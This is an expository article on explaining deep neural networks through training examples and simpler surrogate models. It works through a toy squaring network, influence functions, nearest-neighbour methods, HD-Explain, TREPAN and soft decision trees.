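# Example-based and surrogate-model explanations of deep neural networks

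## What do the two kinds of explanation tell us?

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large networks have billions of parameters. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a stretch of text, with the desired answer, called the label. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs are close to the labels. The trained network often predicts well, and anyone with a copy can inspect every parameter, but nobody can tell from billions of numbers why a particular input led to a particular output.

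Researchers have looked for explanations that people can read. An example-based explanation is a set of training examples, usually with a score for each. A surrogate model is a simpler approximation of the network that people can read to understand the network.

Discussions of both kinds of explanation use a few more terms. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The gradient is the vector of rates at which the loss, or an output, changes with each parameter. Most training methods repeatedly move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. A network computes in layers, and an input's embedding is the vector of activations (intermediate numbers) that the network produces for it at a chosen layer.

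### A network that squares numbers

Suppose a small network is trained on the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with the labels 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, and learns the function f(x) = x² exactly, at least between −2 and 2. (Real networks only approximate the intended function, but assuming an exact fit keeps the arithmetic short.) Why does the network output 2.25 at x = 1.5, an input that was not in its training data?

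An example-based explanation of the network's answer at 1.5 could give the two closest of the five training examples, 1 and 2. Their labels are 1 and 4, which average 2.5, not far from the network's answer. This kind of explanation suits someone who wants to know which data the prediction is based on.

"Lie behind" could mean that the pair resembles the query, which it does, or that the prediction depends on the pair. The direct way to test dependence is to remove one example, train the network again and measure how far the output at 1.5 moves. That change is the example's leave-one-out effect. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain with real training data, accordingly lists similar examples and influential instances as separate formats. It also lists others, including counterfactuals (here, the closest training example for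 which the model predicts something different) and prototypes (a few examples that represent a class or a whole dataset). An attribution score is the number a method gives a training example for its part in one prediction. In some methods the score measures resemblance, while in others, such as influence functions, it estimates dependence.

The other reply describes the function instead of the training data. Near 1.5, the curve x² is almost the same as its tangent line, 3x − 2.25. At 1.5 the line gives 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, which is exactly the network's output. Its slope shows that a small increase in x near this point raises the output by about three times as much, which the two examples did not make plain. The line is a surrogate model, and it suits someone who wants a simpler rule that gives the same outputs. ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data-protection authority, describes a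 surrogate as an understandable proxy for an opaque system and mentions decision trees and rule lists as common choices.

We can find such a line without calculus. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to sample inputs near the one in question, record the network's outputs, optionally give closer inputs more weight, and fit a readable model to the results. On the squaring network, the fitted line approaches 3x − 2.25 as the neighbourhood shrinks. Because the surrogate is fitted to the network's outputs and not to the original labels, it imitates the network's mistakes too.

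The two explanations leave out different things. The surrogate 3x − 2.25 doesn't show which numbers the network trained on, since a second network that had learned the same curve from other inputs would have the same surrogate. The examples 1 and 2 fit both squaring and the line 3x − 2, so they don't show which rule the network learned. Poché and colleagues describe a more everyday case of this second problem, in which a person shown two red, round objects may conclude that colour made them similar when the model was using shape.

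### How far an explanation reaches

The line 3x − 2.25 is a local explanation, which means it covers a single prediction and perhaps its surroundings. The gap between the network's output and the line is exactly (x − 1.5)², so it grows with distance from x = 1.5. Half a unit away, the line is off by 0.25, which may be good enough. At x = −1, the line gives −5.25, while the network gives 1.

A global explanation covers the whole model. If we fit one straight line to all five points, the best fit is the constant 2, which explains none of the variation in the outputs. The curve slopes down on the left and up on the right, and over the five points these slopes cancel. A reader who trusted this surrogate would wrongly conclude that the input has no effect on the output, when the output is the square of the input.

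Other global surrogates fit the network better. One that can include a squared term fits it perfectly everywhere. A small decision tree that predicts 2/3 when x lies between −1.6 and 1.6, and 4 otherwise, accounts for about 95% of the variation over the five training points. At x = 1.5, however, the tree gives 0.67 and the network gives 2.25, so a surrogate can score well on the points checked and still match the network poorly between them.

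Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the choice as a three-way trade-off among the surrogate's complexity, its fidelity to the original model, and its coverage, meaning the region in which it is supposed to hold. A smaller region allows a simpler or more faithful surrogate, but the explanation then covers less of the model's behavior. The choice of region can even change whether a feature appears to count for or against a decision. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, sampled 2,000 points from a circle around one input, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's outputs. The coefficient of the first feature was positive with the widest circle and negative with smaller ones.

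For real networks, nobody knows in advance that a squared term would be enough for the surrogate to match the network. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, doubts that any readable model can capture all the irregularities that a highly non-linear network has learned, and so warns that explanations of single predictions derived from a global surrogate may be inaccurate. She notes that most of the literature explains single predictions directly.

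Example-based explanations can also be local or global. The pair 1 and 2 is local to the query 1.5, and a query at −1.5 would return −1 and −2 instead. Prototypes are global, as is a list of the training examples that most affect the model as a whole.

### Explaining a finished network, or building a readable one

All the explanations covered so far are post-hoc, meaning they are produced after the network is finished and don't change it. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree that makes the predictions itself. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) still make much the same distinction as earlier writers. They group example-based explanations and surrogate models as common post-hoc forms, useful where a transparent model is infeasible, and caution that such explanations can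 be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

The same examples can serve as either kind of explanation, so the two kinds are easy to confuse. If we replaced the squaring network with a predictor that averages the labels of the two nearest training examples, its output at 1.5 would be 2.5. The examples 1 and 2 would explain that output completely, because the predictor used nothing else. They explain the squaring network's output of 2.25 only approximately.

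Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, do something like this with language models. They fine-tune a network as usual, then feed embeddings from its second-to-last layer to a classic method, which makes the final decision in a way that can be traced to particular training examples. One such method is k-nearest neighbours, which takes a majority vote among the k most similar examples (they mostly use five). They call the result a wrapper box. They tested it with three pre-trained language models on two tasks, detecting toxic speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Depending on the dataset, 12% to 27% of comparisons with the original network showed a statistically significant difference in performance, and some of those favoured the wrapper box.

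That result is encouraging for people who want a usable classifier with faithful explanations, but it is weaker evidence about the original network. Two classifiers with the same overall score can disagree on individual inputs, and Su and colleagues write that wrapper boxes do not aim to approximate the neural baseline. The embeddings also remain opaque, because a user can see which five examples determined the prediction but not why the network placed them near the query.

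A complete explanation can be too long to use. Su and colleagues point out that a model may draw on many examples for one prediction. Showing all of them is faithful but overwhelms the reader, while a shorter list is easier to read but leaves out part of the explanation. Limiting the model itself to a few examples may make it less accurate.

### Where the two ideas came from

Surrogates for neural networks are older than deep learning. Researchers were extracting rules from networks by the late 1980s, though many early methods needed a special architecture or training procedure, or assumed that each hidden unit behaved like an on-off switch. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, dropped those requirements. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree by querying the network as a black box. They defined the task as using a trained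 network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs the same way as the network. This definition still fits most work on surrogates.

Craven and Shavlik also distinguished the tree's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which they measured as how often it agrees with the network. On four datasets, including heart disease and votes in the US Congress, fidelity on unseen examples ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Fidelity was lowest on a DNA task, where the tree was right 87.6% of the time, slightly more often than it agreed with the network. Disagreeing with the network is not a defect in a classifier, but every disagreement counts against the tree as an explanation.

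Example-based explanation started separately a few years later, with *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* (Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues, 1999), which proposed using the trained model itself to measure the distance between cases. The paper dealt with medicine, where doctors already reason from earlier patients. For a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, the method compared the hidden-layer activations for a new patient with those for every patient in the training set and presented the closest patients.

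An input's nearest examples depend on where in the network we compare them. Suppose one layer of the squaring network computes the absolute value of x. In that layer's embedding, −1 and −2 are as close to 1.5 as 1 and 2 are, because the layer maps a number and its negative to the same value. A search over the raw inputs would miss this similarity.

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, found that the history is more complicated than the usual citations suggest. Around 1999, a South Korean group used a similar pairing, with the network supplying accuracy and a separate nearest-neighbour search supplying explanations. In the mid-2000s, an Irish group that did not cite the Korean work varied the features of a query, recorded the network's answers, and fitted a linear model to them. The group then used the model's coefficients to decide which features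 should count most in the search for similar cases. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) presented this as a way to find cases that better reflect the black box. The method used a local surrogate to support an example-based explanation about ten years before LIME made local linear surrogates popular.

Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers on 21 distinct systems that paired a network with a case-based explainer in the full sense. Fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested whether the cases helped people understand the model. Caruana and colleagues reported no user trials. For a long time, the belief that examples make good explanations rested mostly on its intuitive appeal.

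### Four points of comparison

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the original network does. Craven and Shavlik measured it by counting matching outputs. Camburu uses a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to accurately describe the process by which the model reaches its decision. A table of stored squares would agree with the squaring network on every entry without squaring anything, so an explanation can meet the first standard without meeting the second.

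Refitting means retraining all or part of the original network to explain it. Fitting the line 3x − 2.25 requires only the network's outputs at a few inputs, whereas computing exact leave-one-out effects for the five training examples requires five new training runs. This is easy for a toy network but infeasible for one with a million training images, which would need a million runs.

Some methods also need saved gradients, or checkpoints from which to compute them, because they trace each example's effect through the steps of training. If nobody saved these, the finished network may not be enough to produce an explanation. Poché and colleagues use the word "intrinsic" only for methods that people must plan for during training but that don't change the final model.

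An explanation may also be of practical use by saving computation, making predictions of its own, or helping people probe what a network has learned. An explanation that is good for one of these uses can be poor for another. The line 3x − 2.25 takes one multiplication and one subtraction to compute, and near x = 1.5 it could replace the squaring network with little loss of accuracy. At x = −1, however, it gives −5.25, while the correct square is 1.

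## How are explanatory training examples found?

Methods for finding explanatory examples score every training example against the query. Many compare the embeddings of the training example and the query. Influence functions compare the gradients of their losses, which show how each would move the parameters. A newer method, HD-Explain, compares how the network's output responds to small changes in each input. For the same network and query, these methods can select quite different training examples.

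### Nearest neighbours in an embedding

Caruana and colleagues used the oldest method to find similar pneumonia patients. We run every training input through the trained network once and store its embedding at a chosen layer. We then compute the query's embedding at the same layer and return the k training examples whose embeddings are closest to it. This requires no retraining or gradients, and we can reuse the stored embeddings for any number of queries.

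Finding the nearest training examples also requires choosing how to compare embeddings. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two embeddings. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The dot product multiplies matching entries and sums them, so it favours long vectors as well as aligned ones. For example, if the query's embedding is (1, 0) and two training examples have embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 4), the Euclidean distances are 0 and about 4.5, and the cosine similarities are 1 and 0.6. Both measures rank the identical embedding first. The dot products are 1 and 3, so the dot product ranks (3, 4) first.

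The layer matters too, as the squaring network showed. Poché and colleagues point out that distances between raw inputs are the same for any network, so they describe the data and not the model. The last hidden layer is a common choice because the network bases its decision on it, but it may have lost details that don't affect the decision. Poché and colleagues also describe a method by Kenny and Keane that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction and then looks for training examples with similar contributions. They found no agreement in the literature on which approach is best.

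A nearest-neighbour search always returns k examples, even where training data are so sparse that none of them is much like the query. The network may also classify some of the examples differently from the query, which would confuse a reader who expected them to support the prediction.

### Searching every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search every layer instead of choosing one. They store each layer's output for every training example. For each query, they find the k nearest training examples at each layer by cosine similarity and collect those examples' labels. They use locality-sensitive hashing because some layers produce tens of thousands of numbers per input. The hashing tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket, so the search only has to check training examples that share a bucket with the query.

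For each possible label, the method counts the neighbours that have a different label. With four layers and k = 75, the value Papernot and McDaniel used, a query has 300 neighbours. If 270 of them have the label "panda", the count for "panda" is 30. The method then compares this count with counts from a calibration set of labelled examples that weren't used in training. If 80% of those examples have a count of at least 30 for their own correct labels, "panda" scores 0.8. The label with the highest score becomes the prediction, and its score is the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that the training data don't support any label well.

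When Papernot and McDaniel gave letters to a model trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6%, appropriately lower than the 33% average for the network's own output probabilities. Comparing the neighbours at each layer also shows where their labels start to agree. For a network that classified traffic signs, the neighbours' labels were most mixed at the early layers. They were even more mixed for images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool the network.

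When used to explain the original network, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors has the same weakness as the wrapper boxes of Su and colleagues. The neighbours explain the prediction made by Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, but not necessarily the network's, even though the two classifiers' accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points of each other on three image datasets.

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate why an image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had treated this error as a sign of bias over skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten training images in the predicted class that were nearest to the photograph in the last hidden layer. The images showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the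 prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours were all white tennis players.

They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first prediction, without ruling out bias. They got this idea from the neighbours but needed the crop to test it.

### Estimating the effect of removing an example

A training example that is close to the query may have had little effect on the prediction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of leaving out a training example without retraining the network, using a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s. The method takes the trained parameters, the labelled training set and a query with a label, which can be the network's own prediction. It gives every training example an attribution score, which may be positive or negative.

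Training minimises the average loss over the n training examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. Suppose we give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z. At the old parameters, the gradient of this new objective is ε·g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The parameters therefore have to move until the total gradient is zero again.

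How far they move depends on curvature, meaning how fast the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters change. With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, written H. A small shift Δ in the parameters changes the gradient of the average loss by about HΔ. The new minimum is therefore roughly where HΔ + ε·g(z) = 0, which gives

Δ = −ε·H⁻¹g(z).

Removing z takes away its 1/n share of the average, so ε = −1/n and the shift is (1/n)·H⁻¹g(z). To find the effect on the query, we take the dot product of this shift with the gradient of the query's loss:

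change in the query's loss ≈ (1/n) · g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

A positive result means removing z would raise the query's loss, so z was helping, and a negative result means z was hurting. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign in front because it describes giving z more weight instead of removing it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign again, so a positive score means removing z should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Interpreting a list of influence scores therefore requires knowing which convention it follows.

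We can check the estimate on a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the values 1, 2 and 6. If the loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)², the best θ is the mean, 3. At θ = 3, the loss on 6 has gradient 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated shift from removing 6 is ⅓ × (−3) = −1. This puts the new θ at 2, but refitting to 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full average, although removing 6 also removes a third of that curvature. With n examples, the true shift is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, which is 1.5 times here and about 1.001 times with 1,000 examples.

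In the same example, if the query's correct value is 5, the gradient of its loss is −2 and the formula gives (−2) × (−1) = 2. The positive sign means the 6 was helping. If the correct value is 2, the gradient is 1 and the formula gives −1, which means the 6 was hurting. Both signs are right, but the true changes in loss are 4.125 and −0.375. The sizes are wrong because the estimated shift was too small and the formula ignores how the query's loss curves as θ moves.

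### Approximating the curvature

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and many networks are far larger. Koh and Liang avoid writing the matrix out by solving for H⁻¹g(query) with an iterative procedure that only needs the product of H and a vector. For any one training example, that product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. They do this once per query, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. For logistic regression (a linear classifier) on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effects of actual retraining.

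Deep networks violate the derivation's assumptions that the loss is shaped like a single bowl and that training reaches the bottom. A deep network's loss has many low points, and training often stops before reaching one. In some directions the loss may be flat or curve downwards, so H may have no usable inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry of H.

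Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the estimates often match retraining poorly in deep networks. Most of the mismatch had three causes:

- Retraining starts from fresh random parameters, while the estimate describes changes near the existing ones.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their current values.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

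In most of their networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the approximate solver were at least ten times smaller than these. The influence estimates were much closer to the effect of removing an example while keeping the network's predictions near their current values than to the effect of retraining without it. An influence score for a deep network is therefore better read as a description of a small adjustment to that network than as a prediction of the result of a new training run.

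Methods for larger networks mainly differ in what they use in place of H⁻¹. Plain gradient similarity leaves it out and takes the dot product or cosine of the two gradients. This takes little computation, but it doesn't account for some parameter changes raising the loss on the rest of the training data more than others.

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer separately. It approximates a layer's curvature matrix with two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have two million in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which improves the approximation.

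Chang and colleagues (2025) developed TrackStar to trace what language models learn in pretraining. It compresses the gradients with a random projection, rescales them using optimiser statistics and an estimate of the curvature, and then normalises each to unit length. The resulting score is a cosine, so an example can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

With such approximations, researchers can compute scores on very large models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran plain gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four GPUs. An example's gradient for a linear layer is built from two smaller pieces, the layer's input and the gradient at its output, so their software can compare two examples' pieces without assembling either gradient. Each run scored only 512 training sequences, so the result shows that the calculation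 fits on the hardware, but not that searching an entire pretraining dataset would take little compute.

### Which measures pass basic tests?

A list of training examples can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) therefore sets three minimum requirements for similarity measures. One, the model randomisation test, compares the trained network's ranking of training examples with the ranking from a network with random parameters. If the rankings are nearly the same, the measure reveals little about what the trained network learned. Another, the identical class test, requires the top-ranked example to belong to the class that the network predicted for the query, so a measure fails if it explains a "cat" prediction with a picture of a dog.

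The identical subclass test is harder. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged each dataset's classes into two new ones and trained a network to tell them apart. Cats and lorries, for instance, might both belong to class A. When the network correctly puts a cat in class A, the top-ranked example should be another cat. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both class tests, gives the expected pass rate of a random ranking as 1/C for C equally common classes.

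Hanawa and colleagues used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with logistic regression and deep networks. These are the average results for some of the measures:

| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
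| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Dot product of gradients | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Only the cosine of gradients did well on all three tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for explanations by similarity. The last hidden layer worked well for finding the right class but no better than raw inputs for finding the right subclass, as we would expect if it had lost detail that the decision didn't need. Using all the hidden layers helped with subclasses, but on some datasets the ranking stayed similar when a random network replaced the trained one, so some of the improvement may have come from the inputs.

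Influence functions and dot products did badly because a few training examples with very long vectors ranked at the top for many queries, whatever the query's class, just as (3, 4) ranked ahead of (1, 0) in the earlier example. Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring vector length.

For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues also worked out why gradients help. The cosine similarity of two examples' gradients equals that of their inputs times that of their errors, where an error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. Two examples' errors can point in opposing directions only if the examples belong to different classes. The same formula applies to the last layer of a deep network, with embeddings in place of inputs. Errors alone were no better than chance at finding subclasses, so the measure needs both parts.

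Influence functions may estimate influence well despite their poor scores. The two class tests check whether an explanation would seem plausible to a user, but the training example whose removal changes a prediction most could be an unusual one from another class. Passing the randomisation test shows only that a measure depends on the trained parameters in some way.

### HD-Explain: comparing input gradients

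A parameter gradient has one number for every parameter, so storing one for each training example takes a lot of memory. Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024), in *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, propose HD-Explain, which uses input gradients instead. An input gradient shows how the network's output would change if we slightly altered each pixel while keeping the parameters fixed. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, it has 3,072 numbers, compared with about 11 million for a parameter gradient of ResNet-18, the network they tested.

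The method borrows from a statistical test of whether data come from a particular distribution. For the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the slope of the log-probability at x is −x. Multiplying this slope by x and adding 1 gives 1 − x². If the data come from this curve, the average of 1 − x² is zero, because the average of x² is the variance, which is 1. If the data have the same mean but a variance of 4, the average is −3, which shows that they don't come from this curve.

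This is a case of Stein's identity, which holds for any suitable function φ. When the data match the distribution, φ times the slope of the log-probability, plus the slope of φ, averages to zero. The bell-curve example uses φ(x) = x. The Stein discrepancy is the largest deviation from zero that any φ in a chosen family produces.

If we define that family with a kernel, the squared discrepancy is the average of a score over all pairs of data points. A kernel gives the similarity of two inputs as an inner product of their feature vectors. HD-Explain uses the individual pair scores instead of their average. For each training example, it computes and stores the input gradient and the predicted log-probabilities of the classes. It computes the same quantities for the query, using the predicted class as the label, and returns the training examples with the highest pair scores.

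The pair score combines an ordinary kernel, which compares the inputs and labels directly, with the stored values, which depend on the network. One part uses only the kernel. Another multiplies the kernel by the dot product of the two examples' stored values, so it is large when the inputs are alike and the network responds to them in similar ways. Two more parts compare each example's stored values with the direction in which the kernel changes.

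The theory requires a probability for each combination of input and label, but a classifier gives only the probability of a label given an input. Sarvmaili and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the model's input distribution matches the training set's and is uniform over the data points. The slope of its log-probability is then zero and drops out, so the pair score doesn't reflect how common an input is. They acknowledge that this assumption looks hasty and defend it only for explaining predictions. They also treat labels as continuous, although labels are discrete.

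One study compared HD-Explain with three other methods: influence functions; representer points, which express a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples; and a version of TracIn, a trajectory-based method, that used only the last checkpoint. The data included everyday objects, house numbers and medical images. To keep the calculations manageable, the study restricted the other three methods to the network's last layer. It also tested a last-layer version of HD-Explain, which makes the comparison fairer.

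To measure precision, Sarvmaili and colleagues added slight noise to a training image and checked whether each method retrieved the original. Both versions of HD-Explain succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the other methods at most 10%. When the images were flipped horizontally instead, the full version did worse because the pixels no longer lined up, while the last-layer version declined less. Across all queries, only 10% to 50% of the examples the other methods returned were distinct, a much lower share than for HD-Explain. Sarvmaili and colleagues also claim that HD-Explain is more consistent, but they didn't measure consistency separately, and the full version's drop on flipped images is evidence against the claim.

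Representer points took the least time, followed by the last-layer version of HD-Explain. The full version was faster than influence functions on every dataset, but faster than TracIn only on the dataset of everyday objects.

The precision test favours methods that match similar-looking inputs. A slightly noisy copy is almost identical to the original, so a plain pixel search would probably find the original from the copy without using the network. With the default kernel, part of HD-Explain's score compares raw inputs directly. HD-Explain still beat the other methods with a simpler kernel that makes this part constant, but the similarity of the raw inputs still affects the rest of the score. Sarvmaili and colleagues found that HD-Explain's top examples often shared the query's colours, background and object position.

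For one misclassified image, HD-Explain returned an example from outside the predicted class. Sarvmaili and colleagues took this as a useful sign that the prediction was doubtful, but the example would fail the identical class test.

### Alike to the network, or influential on it

An embedding search finds training examples that the network represents similarly to the query, but these may not be the ones that influenced its prediction. Suppose the query is a photograph that appears twice in the training set. Both copies are at distance zero from the query, but removing one before training may barely change the prediction, because the network can learn the same thing from the other.

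An influential example can also make a prediction less likely. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and found that many of the harmful training images had the same label as the query. The model treated one 7 as so different from the query, also a 7, that training on it lowered the probability of the correct answer. The dot product of the two images' pixels did not reveal this, because pixel values are never negative, so any two images with the same label appeared to help each other.

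Neither the cosine of gradients nor HD-Explain estimates how much a prediction would change if a training example were removed. The cosine uses the same gradients as an influence function but ignores their lengths and the curvature. Both methods suit a doctor who wants to see past cases that the network processes similarly to the current one, but an engineer deciding which training records to delete needs an estimate of influence.

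## How is a network approximated by a simpler model?

Global surrogates are usually built the same way as local ones. We choose inputs, record the network's outputs, fit a readable model to them, and then check how closely that model agrees with the network on inputs not used for fitting. The inputs don't need to be labeled in advance, because the network's outputs serve as labels, so we can generate as many as we like.

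The final check matters because a surrogate can match the network perfectly on the inputs used to fit it but less closely on new ones. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, sorted an image classifier's activations at four layers into clusters, then predicted each image's class from the clusters it fell into. Fidelity was 100% on the training images but 92.3% on test images. For a second classifier, which sorted images into 20 broad categories, test fidelity was only 61%.

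Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote the aim of the fitting step as a formula. If f is the network and g is a candidate surrogate from some family of readable models, we choose the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

The first term, L, is the fidelity loss, which measures how badly g matches f. The function π sets how much each input counts. A local surrogate gives more weight to inputs near the one being explained, while a global surrogate can weight all inputs equally. The second term, Ω, penalizes complexity, such as the number of leaves (end points that give an answer) in a decision tree.

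Suppose we want a decision tree as a surrogate for the squaring network. We score each tree by adding up its squared errors over the five training inputs, plus a penalty of λ per leaf. A tree with one leaf always predicts 2, and its squared errors total 14. The three-leaf tree from earlier, which predicts 2/3 in the middle and 4 at the ends, has a total error of 0.67. A tree with five leaves, one for each input, has zero error. If λ is 1, the scores are 15, 3.67 and 5, so the three-leaf tree is best. If λ is 0.1, the five-leaf tree is best, and if λ is 10, the one-leaf tree is. The right λ depends on how much error a reader will accept for a shorter explanation, which we can't determine from the network's outputs.

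### Trees that imitate the whole network

Ordinary decision-tree algorithms run short of data as the tree grows. With 300 patients, four levels of even splits leave fewer than 20 patients in each branch, which is too few to choose the next split well. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm avoids this problem by generating more inputs and having the network classify them.

TREPAN first replaces the training labels with the network's predictions. It uses at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split (the setting in the experiments). If too few training examples reach a branch, it generates random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to that branch. A split can test several conditions at once, for example whether a patient has at least two of three symptoms.

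TREPAN grows the tree where a new split could improve fidelity most. It scores each unfinished branch by the share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that receives 40% of inputs, with disagreement on 10% of them, scores 0.04. A branch that receives 10%, with disagreement on 50% of them, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. A branch stops growing once the network almost certainly gives the same answer for every input that reaches it, and in the experiments the whole tree stopped growing at 15 splits.

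Limiting the size kept the trees readable. To recognise DNA regions that code for proteins, a standard algorithm called C4.5 needed 155 splits, while TREPAN averaged 10 and was slightly more accurate. But TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it may generate patients with combinations of values that no real patient has, and the network's outputs for them still affect the tree. The networks were also small, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units, so the results are weak evidence about deep networks.

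*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses a tree with probabilistic splits. Each split computes a weighted sum of the input's values using a set of learned weights, called a filter, then adds a constant and converts the result into a probability of going right. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class. The branch probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train all the splits together, whereas TREPAN chooses them one at a time.

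The tree was trained by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The network's probabilities carry more information than a label. For an untidy 3, the label is just "3", but the network might give 80% to "3" and 15% to "8", so the tree can also learn which digits look alike. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the training targets combined the network's probabilities with the true labels.

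The table compares the accuracy of the original networks, trees trained only on the data, and trees trained using a network. The trees trained only on the data are C4.5 trees in the first four rows and soft trees in the last three.

| Task | Network | Plain tree | Tree trained with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
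| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Connect Four results | Not given | 78.63% | 80.60% |
| Capital letters | 95.9% (several networks) | 78.0% | 81.0% |

The network's help improved the tree on every task, but wherever the network's accuracy is known, the tree remained less accurate than the network.

Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network, so they reported the tree's accuracy but not how often it agreed with the network. We can still calculate limits on the agreement from the two models' accuracies. On the digits, the tree and the network must agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of test images. On the letters, the limits are 76.9% and 85.1%, so the tree disagrees with the networks on at least one letter in seven.

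Frosst and Hinton's trees are also harder to read than one might expect of a decision tree. For a tree of depth eight, the explanation of one prediction consists of the eight filters along the most likely path, and each filter for the digits has 784 weights, one per pixel. Averaging over all the leaves made the tree marginally more accurate, but the explanation would then include all 255 filters, so they used only the most likely leaf.

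The filters of the Connect Four tree, which predicts the result of a game from a board position, show that its first split separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. The paper interprets this as a finding about the game. It isn't evidence that the network makes the same distinction, because a tree can give the same answers as the network while computing them differently.

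These trees use only the network's outputs. Liu and Arık also used its activations, and their surrogate can return the training images closest to a query in the clustered layers, so it provides example-based explanations too. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows that using activations can also make fitting faster. Its algorithm distils a network into a decision tree in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which is faster than the best known algorithms for learning such trees from data or queries alone. The guarantee requires the network's activations to encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly, and this may not be true of a given network.

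### What a smaller region buys

The squaring network shows the trade-off among coverage, complexity and fidelity. A straight line fitted to it over its whole range, from −2 to 2, is off by as much as 2.67. The best line over any half of that range is off by at most 0.67, and over any quarter by at most 0.17. Covering the full range would take two lines to match the 0.67 error and four to match the 0.17 error. We can therefore increase fidelity either by covering less of the network or by making the surrogate more complex.

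Poyiadzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted surrogates within circles of different sizes. Decision trees with no size limit matched the network well in every circle, and the trees were smaller in smaller circles. They also converted a diabetes dataset into a yes-or-no task and fitted linear surrogates, gradually relaxing the penalty on features to let more features in. In smaller regions, the surrogates tended to be more accurate and to need fewer features.

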